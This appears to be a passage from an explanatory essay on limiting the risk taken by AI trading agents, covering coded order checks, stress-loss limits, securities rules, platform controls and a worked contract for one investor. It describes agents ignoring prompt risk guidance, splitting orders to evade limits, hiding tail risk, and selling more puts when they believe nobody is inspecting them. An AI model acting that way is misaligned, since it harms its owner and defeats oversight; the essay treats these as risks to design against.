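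None of this tests how incentives affect the agents, because nobody varied their pay. An agent told that it would keep 20% of profits might have chosen more leverage, or it might have kept following the user's slider setting. Users chose their own settings, so the differences between settings may partly reflect differences between users. Most accounts in the second fleet also held no real money, so the users themselves had little incentive to choose cautious settings.

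The agents weren't successful tail sellers either. Their median position lost about 0.3%, so they didn't make the steady gains that make hidden risk attractive. Their results support the narrower claim that an owner who wants less leverage should limit it directly.

### What an order check has to measure

Software can check each order against limits before sending it to the market. Xia and colleagues describe several such checks, including a cap of 10% of the portfolio in any one share and a limit on value-at-risk. The value-at-risk limit does little to prevent tail selling. A crash with a 5% chance each year has about a 0.02% chance on any given day, so it falls outside the 99% of daily outcomes that such a limit covers.

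For options, a more reliable check is the largest loss the position could cause. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) rates options-trading agents on whether they calculate this loss and enforce a limit on it before entering a trade. It also examines whether a control outside the language model applies to every order and whether the agent can switch that control off. One system was advertised as having limits on order size and value. The limits existed in its code, but neither of the two functions that checked option orders used them, so the agent's potential loss was unlimited.

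Xia and colleagues raise a related problem with using a language model to turn a written policy into limits. The model might produce different rules from the same policy at different times, even though this part of the system is supposed to behave predictably. An owner can avoid most of this problem by having the model draft the rules once, then checking and fixing them herself.

Some evidence suggests that agents stay within limits set in code more reliably than limits set in prompts, partly because they can't exceed coded limits. In Prediction Arena, an experiment described by Wang and colleagues, six language models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. The models often failed to follow risk guidance in their prompts, but a coded cap of 15% of the account per market held throughout. All six still lost between 16% and 31%. A cap on each position can't stop an agent from losing money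 through many small bad trades.

Wang and colleagues' agent has limits on total exposure and related bets, a stop-loss, and a rule that blocks new positions after a large fall in the account's value. They replayed past decisions with different trading rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Adding filters and limits cut the loss to 4.7%. Adjusting the size of each bet as well produced a gain of 15.9%, but that result is weak evidence of future profits because it rests on only 42 trades, some of them still unsettled.

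Many published designs lack such controls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the code of seven academic trading systems and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the language model in any of them. None of the seven could place real orders as released, so anyone who connected one to a broker would have to add the controls too. In the paper's simulated market, automatic halts and strict loss limits prevented the crashes that 400 similar agents otherwise caused or worsened.

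### What laws and platforms limit

Rule 15c3-5, introduced in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), already requires US brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Under the rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), a broker must reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

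An AI agent can't use persuasion to get past a check like this, which makes the rule a good model for an owner's own limits. But the rule's financial controls limit the broker's exposure rather than the owner's, and FINRA's *Market Access* describes the rule's wider aim as protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system. A customer's agent could lose her entire $10,000 deposit on shares bought with cash without the broker losing anything.

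The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also require investment firms that trade by algorithm to set price limits and maximum order sizes, and to be able to cancel all of an algorithm's open orders in an emergency. These duties apply to the firm and give a private investor no guidance on how much risk her agent should take with her savings.

US rules don't yet treat AI agents as a special case. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI In Financial Services* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 FINRA note, explains that firms remain responsible under existing rules for supervising AI-driven activity. FINRA's concerns include agents that exceed their authority because nobody has clearly defined and enforced the limits of that authority.

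Platforms give customers some ways to limit their agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that Coinbase offers a capped sub-account, which it compares to a gift card, and lets the customer restrict which assets the agent trades. Robinhood, by contrast, says that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*, although its support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did. Robinhood added options trading soon after launching its agents.

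A spending cap works like a gift card when an agent buys shares, since the most the agent can lose is what it spends. The cap doesn't limit losses from selling options in the same way. Selling a put brings money in, so a cap that counts only spending would allow the order, however large the possible loss.

### A package for one agent

Suppose an investor gives an agent a $100,000 account and lets it trade shares and options on an index fund priced at $100. She can afford to lose about $15,000. She can negotiate terms with the company that trains and runs the agent, which few retail customers can do today.

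She begins with the position limits, because the right pay depends on how much the agent can lose. The agent can't borrow, and it can put at most $5,000 into any one company. For every option it sells, it must buy another that limits the loss. Whatever it doesn't invest stays in Treasury bills.

Her main limit is a maximum *stress loss* of $10,000. The stress loss is 25% of the value of the shares plus the largest possible loss on the options. The 25% represents a slightly larger fall than the 20% fall of October 1987. Before each order, the broker's software, or other software that the agent can't change, calculates what the stress loss would be and rejects the order if it would exceed the limit.

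The agent already holds $32,000 of shares, which count for $8,000. It plans to sell puts with a strike of $90 for $2 a share. If it also buys puts with a strike of $80 for $1 a share, it collects a net $1 a share and can lose at most $9 a share. Each contract covers 100 shares.

| Proposed order | Cash collected | Largest loss on the options | Total stress loss | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
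| Two protected puts | $200 | $1,800 | $9,800 | Accepted |
| Three protected puts | $300 | $2,700 | $10,700 | Rejected |
| One unprotected put | $200 | $8,800 | $16,800 | Rejected |

The first and last orders each bring in $200, and without a crash they would look identical on a monthly statement. The difference between them shows up only in the check on the largest loss.

She adds a second limit for individual shares, based on volatility. She allows up to $5,000 in a share that typically moves 1% a day and up to $1,000 in one that moves 5%, so a full position in either gains or loses about $50 on an ordinary day. This limit corrects the main fault in the second DX Research Group fleet. It can't replace the stress limit, because volatility is often low just before a crash.

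The company receives a small fixed fee and 8% of any profit, and it covers 10% of any loss. Fair gambles are unattractive to it because its share of losses is larger than its share of profits. A coin toss for $5,000 would earn the company $400 or cost it $500, an average loss of $50. The company would also lose money on average by selling the two protected puts if they were fairly priced, with a 90% chance of earning the account $200 and a 10% chance of losing it $1,800. If the chance of success were 95%, the company would earn about $6 on average, so it might still sell them. But the investor would then profit on average too, and in a crash she would lose less than 2% of the account on the options.

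To guarantee its share of losses, the company posts $2,000 in Treasury bills and keeps the interest. This covers 10% of any loss up to $20,000. Even if the options lost the maximum, the shares would have to fall by about 57% for the loss to reach that amount. Without position limits, the agent could lose the whole $100,000, so the company would have to post five times as much, $10,000, to cover the same share.

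Loss-sharing, like any collateral, affects the agent only through the company. The contract should therefore require the company to train the agent on a reward that has the same two slopes, includes simulated crashes and has no lower limit. The investor can't easily verify how the agent was trained, which is another reason to keep the position limits even if the pay terms look right.

The stress tests check whether the limits are sensible. Every week, software calculates what the account would be worth after a 40% fall in shares if the agent couldn't sell anything on the way down. The present portfolio would lose $14,600, just within what the investor can afford. Before the agent gets any money, the company runs it in pairs of simulated markets that look the same until one of them crashes. In only some of these simulations, the company tells the agent that someone is inspecting its positions.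 The agent fails the test if it sells more puts when it thinks nobody is looking.

The investor also compares each month's profit with the holdings. In a month when shares rise 1%, $32,000 of shares should earn about $320, plus a little interest from the Treasury bills. If the account gains $1,500, she should find out where the rest came from. Foster and Young's argument for transparency is most useful here, because she can investigate the unexplained profit years before a crash would reveal its source.

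After a year, she may want to give the agent more authority. She raises the stress limit to $12,000 if the agent has stayed within its rules, passed new simulations and earned profits that its holdings explain. A modest loss doesn't disqualify it. The company's collateral rises by the same proportion, to $2,400. She doesn't base the decision on a good first year, because selling tail risk usually produces one, and promising more money for good returns would add a convex bonus to the fee.

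The agent can lose authority much faster than it gains it. If it splits a large order to get around a limit, or if nobody can explain a profit, the software blocks new positions that day and a person decides how to close the old ones. If the company replaces the underlying model, the stress limit returns to $10,000 and the simulations start again, because a year of good conduct by the old model is weak evidence about how the new one will trade.
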